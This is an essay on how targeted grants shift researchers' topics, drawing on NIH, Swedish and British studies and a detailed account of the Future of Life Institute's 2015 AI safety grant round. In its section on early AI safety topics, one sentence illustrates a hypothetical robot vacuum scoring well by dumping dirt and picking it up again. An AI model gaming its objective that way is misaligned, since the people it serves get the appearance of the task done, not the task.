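# How targeted grant programs changed which problems AI researchers study

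## What it means for a grant to change a researcher's problems

A targeted grant is money reserved for research on a topic the funder chooses. Governments have long used such grants to push science toward particular diseases and technologies. Since 2015, foundations and government agencies have also used them to pay for research on AI safety, roughly the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want and stay under human control.

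The funders want their money to change what researchers work on, but it is hard to tell whether it does. Someone who takes money for AI safety and then publishes on AI safety may have been planning to do so anyway, or may have done similar work for years under another name. In *Governing Science*, the sociologists Gläser and Laudel (2016) reviewed the research on how policy and funding affect the content of science. They accepted that targeted money produces more work on the intended topic, along with a good deal of work that is only presented as fitting it, but they found only a few studies of how researchers' topics actually change.

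### From call to report

A targeted grant begins with a call, or request for proposals, in which the funder names the topic. Researchers send in proposals, other researchers score them, and the funder pays for the best ones until the money runs out. The winners do the work, publish, and report back to the funder.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) describes how targeted calls for research work at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. For each call, the NIH sets money aside and convenes a separate panel of reviewers. Some calls start with members of Congress, who use the annual budget to request research on particular topics. Others start with NIH staff, who told Myers that they look for "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Myers points out that scientists probably like these areas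 less, so these calls offer money for work that most of them have chosen not to do.

With an open grant, the researcher chooses the topic. The NIH asks only that it fit the agency's broad health mission, and the proposal competes with the others submitted that year. But Gläser and Laudel report that reviewers favour proposals close to the applicant's previous work, which tends to keep researchers on their old topics. Those who want to start something new often have to "bootleg" the money from a grant for something else.

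The proposal doesn't determine what the researcher ends up doing, either. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) notes that funders often renegotiate a project after review. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for *Why researchers change direction* and found that changes of direction between grant and publication were common. Some followed a failed experiment or a lucky result, some came from collaborators, and several interviewees described institutions moving malaria researchers onto COVID. Finding out what researchers worked on therefore requires looking at their papers, since a list of awards shows only what they proposed.

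### What "AI safety" covered in early 2015

The best guide to what the term covered is the list of topics in Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which *AI Magazine* had already printed in 2015. They drafted it with input from participants in a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. Stuart Russell is co-author of the standard AI textbook. Max Tegmark, a physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that ran its own AI safety grant round in 2015.

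The list is broad. Its near-term half opens with economics (which jobs will machines take over, and in what order?) and moves on to law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars and the control of autonomous weapons. Then comes computer science, under four headings:

- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't behave badly all the same. A robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to pick up as much dirt as possible can do very well by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.
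- Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means that people can still step in once the system is running.

The long-term half covers the same four headings for much more capable systems. Its questions include how to verify a program that rewrites itself and how to build a "corrigible" system, one that does not try to stop people from switching it off or giving it a new purpose.

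Much of the near-term material was old. On verification, Russell and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers had checked mathematically against its specification by 2009. On security, they cite a 2000 doctoral thesis on using machine learning to detect intrusions. Even in the long-term half, they recommend a method Russell had been publishing on since 1998, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's preferences from their behaviour.

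A verification researcher could win an AI safety grant in 2015, continue the same work, and still be doing AI safety by the list's standard. Relabelling old work is hard to detect because much of the list overlapped with existing research. A change of problem is easier to detect in a topic like corrigibility. It had almost no literature, so anyone who took it up after a career in another area was clearly doing something new.

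### Four things a grant can do

*Redirection* means that an established researcher takes up questions they would not have studied without the grant. For example, an expert on proving operating systems correct might use the money to study what one can prove about a program that learns.

*Recruitment* means that people enter a topic because of the grant money. A philosophy student might write a dissertation on machine ethics because the grant covers the stipend.

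*Continuation* means that the grant pays for work on the topic that the recipient was already doing or would have done anyway. Gläser and Laudel describe a 1996 comparison of Dutch and Canadian scientists under national priority programmes. The Canadians used the programmes as another source of money for their existing research, while the Dutch expanded their specialties in the direction the programmes had set.

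*Relabelling* means describing existing work in the funder's vocabulary without changing its questions or methods. A security group might put "AI safety" in the title of the intrusion-detection project it has run since 2005. Vague names for fields make this easier. Gläser and Laudel call them umbrella terms and say they can suggest a joint effort where none exists.

The Dutch and Canadian case suggests that these outcomes don't depend only on the call. According to the 1996 study, part of the difference was that Dutch researchers had enough general funding to follow the new priorities with additional work, while the Canadians needed the targeted money to keep going. A researcher's standing probably matters too. For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists in Australia and Germany and found that how they adapted to funding differed between the two countries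 and between top scientists and the rest.

A single grant can have several of these four effects. Suppose a professor who has worked on inverse reinforcement learning for a decade wins one. The professor's own papers are continuation. A doctoral student who comes over from physics is a recruit, and a postdoc who drops speech recognition to join the project is redirection. If the professor also adds a paragraph about safety to a nearly finished robotics paper, that is relabelling. An evaluation that covers only the professor will miss the student and the postdoc, whose problems changed most.

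### Four tests

To tell the outcomes apart, we need to know what the recipients would have studied without the grant. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, but there are four indirect ways to infer it, and each compensates for a weakness in the others.

The obvious way to check whether a grant changed a researcher's problems is to compare their papers from before and after the grant. This identifies researchers who were already working on the topic. But it doesn't work for students, who have no earlier papers, and it can't separate the grant's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. Gläser and Laudel give an example of the second problem. In 1989 Spain began to pay academics more if they published in international journals. The number of Spanish articles in such journals rose, and one group of analysts credited the scheme. Critics then looked at researchers whom the scheme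 did not cover and found a similar rise.

To tell whether a grant changed what its winners study, we can compare them with applicants who lost. The losers also wanted to work on the topic and were exposed to the same trends in the field. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009) compared winners and losers across 671 applications in the social sciences and 668 in the life sciences. Winners had better publication records than the losers as a whole, but did worse on citations than the best of the losers. Comparing winners with all losers therefore mixes the effect of the money with the effect of being a stronger researcher, so it makes sense to use only applicants who narrowly missed.

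Losing applicants may also find money elsewhere, in which case the comparison understates the effect of funding. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) checked for this among narrow winners and narrow losers at the NIH. Over the next ten years, the two groups got similar amounts from the National Science Foundation, the other big US public funder. The check could not cover every source.

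Applying for a grant may itself change researchers. In *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin compared 775 applicants to Sinergia, a Swiss programme for collaborative research, with similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants went on to publish more and to draw on a wider range of journals, whether or not they won. Winning made them more likely to write papers with their co-applicants but had no significant effect on individual productivity. These results are only suggestive, because Sinergia is open to all topics and applicants may differ from non-applicants in ways that matching can't capture. Still, if writing a proposal on AI safety is enough to interest someone in the subject, comparing winners with losers would measure the effect of the money but miss part of the effect of the call for proposals, because the losers' interests would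 have changed too.

Changes also differ in whether they outlast the grant. A researcher who returns to the old topic as soon as the money stops has done the work the funder paid for, which may be all the funder wanted, but hasn't joined the new field for good. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, notes that the long-run effect of this kind of funding is unclear. The high cost of switching topics, which Myers measured at the NIH, keeps most researchers from moving, but it also gives those who have bought the equipment and learned the literature a reason to stay.

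An evaluator who looks too early can mistake a temporary change in research for a lasting one. In 2001 the US government restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. According to Gläser and Laudel, American work with the cells declined until 2003 but recovered by 2007, thanks to foreign collaborators and to elite universities with other sources of money.

The last test is meant to detect relabelling. Titles and abstracts are easier to change than methods and reading habits. Ayoubi and colleagues measure changes in reading habits by counting the journals that a scientist cites in the five years after applying but did not cite in the five years before. Applicants averaged 99 such journals, compared with 70 for matched non-applicants. For AI research, it would probably be better to count cited papers, since so much of the field publishes in the same few conferences. If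 a researcher's abstracts mention "safety" much more often but the reference lists and proofs look the same as before, the researcher has most likely relabelled existing work.

### An invented example

A hypothetical study could compare researchers who won AI safety grants with similar researchers who applied and narrowly lost, by counting the share of each group's papers that are on AI safety.

| Share of papers on the topic (invented) | Before the grant | During the grant | Three years after it ended |
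|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 20% | 50% | 42% |
| Comparable losers | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Difference | 0 points | 10 points | 2 points |

Someone who looked only at the winners would report that the grants raised the share by 30 points. But the losers' share went up by 20 points without any grant, and that is the best available estimate of the general trend. The grants explain the rest:

(50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 points.

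Three years after the money stopped, the same calculation gives (42 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 2 points. Most of what the grants added has gone, even though the winners still work on the topic twice as much as they used to. A funder could truthfully report that doubling, but almost all of it is due to the trend.

The calculation assumes that, without the grant, the winners would have followed the same path as the losers. It also counts each paper as either on the topic or off it, so only the fourth test will show whether some of the 10 points are old work under new titles. Small groups are also a problem, because one paper is 10 points for a researcher who publishes ten in a period.

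### Acknowledgements and keywords

Reading every paper by every applicant takes a very long time, so many studies rely on two cheaper kinds of data.

One way to connect grants to papers is the funding acknowledgement, the note in a paper that names who paid for the work. It requires no help from the funder and can turn up papers that other methods miss. *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas, 2016) mentions a study of the Austrian Science Fund that found more than half of the fund's publications only through acknowledgements.

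Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, checked 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011 by hand. Only 52% named a funder (an automated search of computer science papers had found 56%). Most of the rest had not left out a funder. When the team wrote to a sample of researchers who had named none, most of those who replied said that their employer had paid or that the work had needed no funding. The team estimated that under 3% of all papers had failed to name a funder they should have named.

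The main difficulty is working out which funder paid for what. Papers that named any funder named 3.3 on average, and Grassano and colleagues found that one usually can't tell which funder supported which author. If six people write a paper and thank five funders, the AI safety grant among them may have paid for the central idea or for one author's travel. Databases add further errors. Web of Science, a large commercial index of publications, had the wrong number of funders for about a third of the papers where a comparison was possible. In one case it listed several organisations as funders of a paper that reported having no funding.

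Paul-Hus and colleagues add that Web of Science has usable acknowledgement data only from 2009, that its science index takes acknowledgements only from articles and reviews, and that it records them only if they are in English. AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so the index could miss many of their acknowledgements. Authors also write the acknowledgements themselves, and can leave a grant out or credit it with a paper it had little to do with, which makes the grant look more productive. Even a perfect record would show only who funded the work, not whether the grant changed what the researcher studied or supported what they were already doing.

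Keyword counts are the other easy method. They can show when a vocabulary spread and who picked it up, but they are much worse at showing what people studied. Some of the errors are noise. When Myers ran the abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* through the US National Library of Medicine's automatic indexer, the indexer assigned it the term for mechanical elasticity. Other errors come from how a field is defined. Grassano and colleagues point out that their search for tumours would miss a study of blood vessels in healthy tissue, even though a funder might well regard it as cancer research.

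With AI safety, the errors also tend to overstate how much research changed. Russell and colleagues cite an older paper, from 2010, on the verification of artificial neural networks. The topic is on their list, but a search of titles for "AI safety" would not find the paper. If the same researchers had written a similar paper in 2016 with that phrase in the title, the count would have gone from zero to one without any change in their research.

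## How biomedical scientists responded to targeted NIH grants

The NIH study by Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, is the best measurement of how targeted grants affect which problems scientists choose. He combined NIH application records from the 2000s, including losing proposals, with applicants' papers from before and after they applied. A typical call for proposals offered $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. That sum probably covers only one year, since a typical competition had about nine winners and the average grant in his data paid about $400,000 in its first year.

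Myers asked how much money it takes to get scientists to apply for grants outside their usual area, and whether winning one changes what they publish.

### How much it costs to change direction

To measure how far a call lay from a scientist's usual work, Myers used the algorithm behind the "related articles" on PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. It compares two texts topic by topic:

similarity(a, b) = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in a) × (weight of the topic in b).

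A topic gets more weight if it appears often in the text but in few other papers. Two abstracts that repeatedly mention the Zika virus therefore score higher than two that share only the word "patients". Myers ran the algorithm on scientists' earlier papers and the text of each call.

He then looked at who applied. Pairing about 140,000 scientists with the calls gave 20 million chances to apply, and the scientists took about one in 1,800 of them. These decisions show how much extra money scientists require to move further from their current work, because if they are as likely to apply to a call offering less money close to their work as to one offering more money further away, the difference in money makes up for the extra distance.

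Calls for applications that offer more money attract more applicants, and the added competition deters scientists from applying, so a simple comparison understates their interest in money. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the amount of money available and the similarity of the topic to the scientist's work. He added up the other scientists' chances to get the expected number of rivals, then estimated the decisions again with that number included. In one version of the model, this raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%. Even so, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has roughly 100 times the effect of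 being at the 80th percentile.

Myers's main result is that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to shift a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation, which is a fairly small change. His example is a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project, and testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in that species, would be about one standard deviation further away. On his estimate, the team would want four times the expected funding to choose the simian immunodeficiency virus project over the dengue one.

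The size of NIH awards also suggests that scientists find it hard to switch topics. Targeted grants paid about 8% more in their first year than open grants in the same research area and year. If scientists could switch easily, more of them would enter the better-paid competitions until the advantage disappeared.

Many calls target areas that scientists probably like less, so part of this price may compensate them for working there rather than for switching. Myers also says that scientists often change their work by this much on their own, so the price seems to be for moving to the topics the funder wants.

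Scientists also change topics when keeping their current ones would reduce their funding. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) covers American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and then had trouble getting federal grants as relations between the two countries worsened. Those who kept their topics lost more funding than comparable scientists, while those who switched did not. Those who switched may have been better at raising money anyway, so this is weaker evidence than Myers's.

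### One million dollars or four

Myers has given two different estimates of how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction. In the abstract of the 2018 working version of his paper, he gave a figure of an extra $1 million a year for a change of one standard deviation. In his 2019 summary, he wrote that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change.

These are almost certainly the same estimate. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, describes the working version and attaches the extra $1 million a year to a field "30% less" similar. He also gives four years as the usual length of the grants, and four years at $1 million is $4 million. The percentages fit too. In his lecture slides, Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, puts the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that 1% more expected funding buys a 0.1% change in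 similarity. A fourfold increase is 300% more money, and

0.1 × 300% = 30%.

This stretches a rule for small changes a long way, but it suggests that "30%" and "one standard deviation" describe the same move.

The published article supports the fourfold increase for one standard deviation. Its online appendix restates the main result in those terms, and its abstract gives no dollar amount. The $1 million is the extra cost per year, and the $4 million is best read as the extra cost over a whole grant, although the 2019 wording makes it sound like the full award. Either way, $4 million is more than the average NIH grant in the data, which came to $1.9 million over its lifetime.

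### Equal proposals, different budgets

Scientists' willingness to apply for a grant doesn't show what they do once they have the money, so Myers compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good.

He could do this because NIH review panels specialise in a type of science, while the institutes that pay for the grants mostly specialise in a group of diseases and have separate budgets. A proposal sent to an institute that can afford twelve grants in a competition may therefore win, while another with the same score loses because its institute can afford only seven.

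Myers measured each proposal's distance from the funding cutoff and used only the differences in who won grants that this distance explained. This largely removes the advantage of stronger scientists from the comparison. Among the 4,949 applications to targeted calls, a proposal one standard deviation further from the cutoff was about 17 percentage points less likely to win.

Scientists who won grants published more than applicants who did not, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Dinerstein estimates the gain in publications at 16–24% in the working version. The grants therefore redirected some research. But Myers reports in his 2019 summary that both effects faded after four to five years, about when a four-year grant ends and its last papers come out. According to Dinerstein, many of the scientists returned to their earlier interests.

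Myers seems to contradict this in slides from 2023, answering "yes" to the question "Are re-directions persistent?" But the year-by-year estimates in the published appendix stop five years after the award decision. Even a change still visible then would barely have outlasted the grant, so the estimates offer little evidence that the grants permanently redirected scientists.

### Better applicants or better grants

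Targeted grants cost more, and Myers changed his mind somewhat about whether they are worth it. In the working version, he described the costs and benefits of targeted and open research as "quite similar". In the published abstract, he concludes that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost.

The gain in publications from targeted grants seems to come from who applies. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) interpret Myers's results as an effect of the scientists and the kinds of science involved, with the format of the grant mattering little. Myers's figures on journal quality fit this interpretation. After he adjusted for differences between the applicants and their projects, winning either kind of grant raised the average impact factor of a scientist's journals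 by the same 7%.

A call for proposals can therefore be good value without changing what anyone studies. If it attracts productive researchers who already work on the topic, the funder gets plenty of papers, but the researchers mostly continue what they were doing.

A later survey also found that grants affect who applies more than what recipients do. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American professors how a hypothetical grant of random size and length, to spend on any research they liked, would change their plans. Making the grant 15–30% larger or longer changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to try something less related to their current work. The grants were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that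 a funder who wants new topics can't get them just by offering more money.

### Is it the money or the call?

A Swedish study casts doubt on the idea that grant money itself redirects research. Mancuso and Broström obtained every application to 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018, including one on software. There were 1,234 applications and 152 winners. They compared the text of each call with the titles and abstracts of papers its applicants published from five years before the call to five years after. They did the same for similar Swedish scientists who had not applied.

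Applicants moved toward the topic by 0.12 standard deviations more than non-applicants. But the losers on their own moved by almost exactly as much, and the winners did not move significantly faster than the losers. The result survived into the journal version, Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*

This has two possible explanations. Writing a proposal may give people ideas and collaborators that they keep after a rejection, much as Ayoubi and colleagues found in Switzerland. Or the applicants may already have been moving toward the topic, in which case neither the call nor the money changed much. Mancuso and Broström say they haven't definitively separated the two. Their study included only 152 winners, so it could also have missed a modest effect of the money.

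It isn't obvious why Myers found a difference between winners and losers when the Swedish study did not. The Swedish study matched applicants who looked alike, so its results are more likely to be biased by hidden differences than Myers's, which rely on chance differences in budgets. Rejected Swedish applicants may also have found it easier to fund their work another way than those rejected by the NIH.

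If calls for proposals have some influence on research apart from the money they offer, naming a topic might be a cheap way to influence what scientists study. The NIH now posts "highlighted topics", which tell scientists what interests it but direct them to its general funding competitions. For example, *Advancing "Science of Science" Research* (2026) states that it is not a funding opportunity. Whether such notices change what anyone studies is an open question, but the Swedish evidence suggests it is worth testing.

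Studies that compare targeted grants with open ones disagree as well. Madsen and Nielsen's *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (2024) matched 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with targeted grants changed topics more than those with open grants, but both groups tended to return to their earlier topics when the funding ended. This result is close to what Myers found, and it covers fields outside medicine.

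In Norway and Switzerland, by contrast, *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), found no clear evidence that targeted grants shift topics more than open ones. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the same researchers' output as a whole changed only gradually, so an evaluator who counted only the credited papers would have greatly overestimated the shift. An earlier report from the same project, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, had noted a "close alignment" between what researchers published and what targeted programmes funded. This would be expected if much of the money went to researchers already working on those topics.

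Programme design probably explains some of the disagreement. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared American scientists who won clean-energy grants with similar scientists. The winners moved toward the topic of their grant, most of all under ARPA-E, a government energy agency that seeks out people new to the field. General calls from the National Science Foundation produced less movement. This is the best recent evidence that a funder can attract outsiders if it tries to. It doesn't settle the Swedish question, though, because comparing matched scientists may mix the effect of winning a grant with the effect of choosing to apply.

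*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that when targeted funding takes scientists away from familiar areas, their papers may have less impact. A funder that wants the strongest papers soon therefore has reason to choose specialists, even though they are the least likely to change topics because of the funding.

### From biology to computer science

Researchers in much of computer science should need less money to switch topics. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a theorist who takes up a new problem may need no equipment. Experiments on large AI models are an exception. But his estimate also includes the effort of learning a new literature and the sacrifice of giving up preferred work, and computer scientists face both. An expert in software verification who turns to neural networks, for example, still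 has a lot to learn.

When researchers can switch topics easily, they are also more likely to be able to leave when the grant ends. A given sum might therefore redirect more people in AI than in biology, but for less time.

Research topics also change faster in AI than in biomedicine. Over five years, much of the field may take up a subject that was obscure when the grants began, so comparing grant recipients with losing applicants matters even more.

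The grants also differ in size. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round split about $7 million among 37 projects, so its average grant was roughly a tenth of the lifetime value of an average grant in Myers's data. If AI researchers needed as much money to change topics as biomedical scientists did, a grant of that size would hardly persuade an established professor to switch.

A targeted grant could still pay for a student, but Myers's results provide little evidence about students. The applicants to his targeted calls had won their first major NIH grant about eight years earlier on average, and only a fifth counted as new investigators. Dugoua (2025), in *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, notes that economic models of energy research often treat the total number of researchers as fixed. Dugoua counts doctoral dissertations on energy technology from 1980 to 2020 to test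 whether funding from the US Department of Energy increases that number. A similar count for AI safety would include the students whom before-and-after comparisons miss.

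## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran the first peer-reviewed grant competition for AI safety research. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave most of the money. The rest came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that then worked closely with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for contributing at the time, and two years later it published a review that included its guesses about which projects would have gone ahead without the round.

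### From Puerto Rico to 37 awards

The competition grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where the Future of Life Institute brought together 79 people for three days of talks on the future of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both the institute and Skype, paid for the meeting. The institute's 2015 annual report, *Making a Difference*, lists three main results: the open letter on AI, the research priorities that Russell and colleagues drew up, and a promise of $10 million from Musk. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the letter's signatures persuaded him. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised, reported that most of his gift would pay for technical AI research.

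The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) shows how fast the round moved. The institute issued its call on 22 January and closed the first stage on 1 March. For that stage, a project team needed only a summary of 300–500 words, a rough budget and the lead researcher's CV. A panel then invited the most promising teams to send full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. The institute announced the winners on 1 July, and the longest grants ran until August 2018.

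Applicants asked for $105 million in all. The institute had set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for this round and kept about $4 million for later. According to *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-stage applications and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising ones unfunded. In May they told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

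Open Philanthropy also had a say in the selection through one of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says these would probably not have advanced past the first stage without him. Ten advanced and four won grants, so he may have decided more than a tenth of the awards.

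Sources differ on how much the institute awarded. Its July 2015 announcement gave the total as about $7 million, and its annual report gave $7.1 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later web page, gives $6.5 million. The 37 amounts listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. The higher figures may describe the money available, since Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution total $7,186,000. The listed amounts are recommendations, so the final payments may have differed a little.

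### The 37 projects

The institute made 32 project grants, four grants for meetings and training, and one grant for a research centre. The table groups all 37 by subject, with rounded amounts in thousands of dollars. A few could go in more than one row. For example, Ramana Kumar's project uses formal verification to study systems that improve themselves.

| Subject | Projects, by lead researcher | Total |
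|---|---|---|
| Verification and security | Aiken: proofs that inference programs are correct (101); Platzer: faster verification of AI in cars, aircraft and robots (200); Rubinstein: attacks on learning systems (99) | 399 |
| Reliable and explainable systems | Dietterich: acting safely in situations nobody modelled (200); Ermon: probabilistic reasoning with guarantees (250); Li: when a deep network is likely to be wrong (122); Liang: detecting failures in learning systems (255); Veloso: robots that explain their decisions (200); Ziebart: avoiding overconfident predictions (134) | 1,161 |
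| Learning what people want | Russell: aligning a machine's values with people's (343); Evans: inferring preferences from imperfect choices (227); Ouyang: inferring what a computer user means (100); Christiano: acting as a human overseer would have (50); Sotala: human-like moral concepts (20) | 740 |
| Ethical rules for machines | Rossi: ethics in joint human and machine decisions (275); Conitzer: moral judgement in AI (200); Weld: planning without harmful side effects (200) | 675 |
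| Control of advanced AI | Fallenstein: theory of aligning superintelligence (250); Steunebrink: guiding self-improving systems (197); Herd: stability of brain-like motivation (98); Weller: AI agents that police other agents (50); Kumar: reasoning about self-modification (37) | 632 |
| Economics and markets | Parkes: incentives among many AI systems (200); Wellman: trading algorithms and financial stability (200); Webb: policy for an automated economy (76) | 476 |
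| Law and professional ethics | Roff: human control of autonomous weapons (137); Wooldridge: a code of ethics for AI research (125); Asaro: legal liability for autonomous systems (117) | 379 |
| Forecasting and strategy | Bostrom: Oxford–Cambridge policy centre (1,500); Cotton-Barratt: which safety work to fund (120); Baum: routes to superintelligence (100); Grace: when human-level AI may arrive (49); Selman: how far AI can scale beyond humans (25) | 1,794 |
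| Meetings and training | Wallach: workshops on controlling autonomous machines (180); Salamon: reasoning skills for AI students (112); Steinhardt: summer programme for gifted school students (88); Vardi: summit on AI and work (69) | 449 |
| All 37 projects | | 6,705 |

In its call for proposals, the institute had expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. The 22 technical projects in the first five rows got 54%. Forecasting and strategy got 27%, mostly because of the centre, while meetings and training got only 7%.

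By far the largest award went to the centre, which expanded existing groups. The University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that its Future of Humanity Institute would share the grant with CSER and, with the money, become the world's largest research institute in its area.

### How the rules shaped the topics

The institute wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone, so its call for proposals asked for research too long-term, speculative or unfashionable for ordinary funders. It warned that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA or a company. On paper, this is a strong safeguard against paying researchers to continue what they were already doing.

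Other criteria favored researchers who stayed close to their existing work. The institute judged teams partly on their qualifications for the proposed topic and asked the lead researcher for up to five earlier publications relevant to it. Full proposals also had to explain how the project fit with the applicant's current research. Someone coming from another field was at a disadvantage on each of these criteria. The institute gave priority to research that would still help once AI greatly exceeded its abilities at the time, but it also accepted work on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be important first steps. A specialist in reliable software could meet that condition without changing their research much.

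The institute's original call offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. After the first stage, it emailed applicants that it expected a much higher success rate for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and another significant increase at $100,000. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget," it wrote. Ten of the 32 project grants fell below the original range, and only three exceeded $250,000. The largest, Stuart Russell's, was $342,727.

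Small budgets suit theory, literature reviews and additions to a lab that already has staff and equipment. They are much less useful to a team that has to hire people and run large experiments. The advice therefore probably favoured researchers who could build on what they already had.

A condition on Musk's money made matters worse. The institute had to spend $2 million a year for three years, but all the projects were due to start at the same time. If the panel had put $200,000 into one-year projects, it would have had $1.8 million a year left for three-year projects with equal annual budgets, or $5.4 million in total. The round would have spent $5.6 million, leaving $400,000 unused.

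Open Philanthropy's contribution avoided this problem because the institute could spend it on shorter projects. Its staff also asked some teams to spread one or two years of work over a longer period, and many agreed. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, helped redesign the budgets, and Open Philanthropy thought about ten projects would have lost some value without this. But spreading a small grant over three years leaves less money for each year.

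According to Open Philanthropy, some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the two stages. Its staff had no chance to ask them why, but they did talk to several others who considered withdrawing and then stayed in. Those applicants complained that the proposals were long for such modest sums. There was also some confusion about which topics were eligible and about the rule that universities could take no more than 15% of a grant for overheads such as buildings and administration.

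Open Philanthropy suspected that the withdrawals helped explain why the winners did so little work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Only two of the 37 public summaries mention it. Fuxin Li proposed to study when image-recognition networks make mistakes, and Kaj Sotala wanted to see whether deep learning could produce human-like moral concepts. Together they received about $142,000, or 2% of the total. The institute's preference for work that companies wouldn't fund may also have kept the number low, since companies were already investing in deep learning. Nearly all advanced AI now relies on deep learning, so the round largely missed the technology that safety researchers would later need to understand.

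### What Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2015

Open Philanthropy saw the round as the first set of grants meant explicitly to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. So besides funding extra projects, it wanted academics to feel that applying had been worth their time, and it worried that rejecting talented people would put them off the subject.

Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that this round would have funded the extra projects without its grant, because the institute had capped Musk's contribution at $6 million. It also thought that some of the winners would probably have found money elsewhere, which partly conflicts with the institute's aim of funding work that would otherwise go undone. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a major concern, because it doubted that most of the projects would have found another funder and expected much of the benefit to come from the growth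 of the field.

Open Philanthropy was impressed by the applicants, although it found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute had led it to expect. It thought the main risk was that the research would turn out to be useless for AI safety. It didn't expect ever to know with confidence how well the projects were succeeding.

It also disclosed many personal ties to the applicants. Five applicants had worked for the Future of Humanity Institute or been associated with it, as had one of the GiveWell analysts involved in the decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that already worked on the safety of superintelligent AI, submitted two proposals, and its former director had become a GiveWell analyst. A competition meant to bring in mainstream academics thus also drew on a small circle of people already committed to the subject, though these ties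 don't show that the panel chose badly.

### The 2017 review

By April 2017 the projects had been running for about a year and a half. Lempel reviewed them with Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute to run the round and now led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI risk. Their review put many of the projects into groups:

- Four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the round.
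- Six projects dealt with policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy thought it somewhat likely that at least some of them would have happened anyway, and unlikely that it would have wanted to fund them directly.
- Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects with or without the round.
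- Two grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme for school students. Open Philanthropy later funded both itself.

These groups account for at most 29 of the 37 projects, so at least eight projects got no verdict. Some of the groups may well overlap, since Owen Cotton-Barratt's project, for example, dealt with strategy and came from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

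Open Philanthropy judged only nine projects, about a quarter of the total, to be both promising and dependent on the round. It gave no opinion on whether the four it liked best would have happened without it. It also did not distinguish between established researchers who changed topics and students who were new to the field, so the nine projects could involve both.

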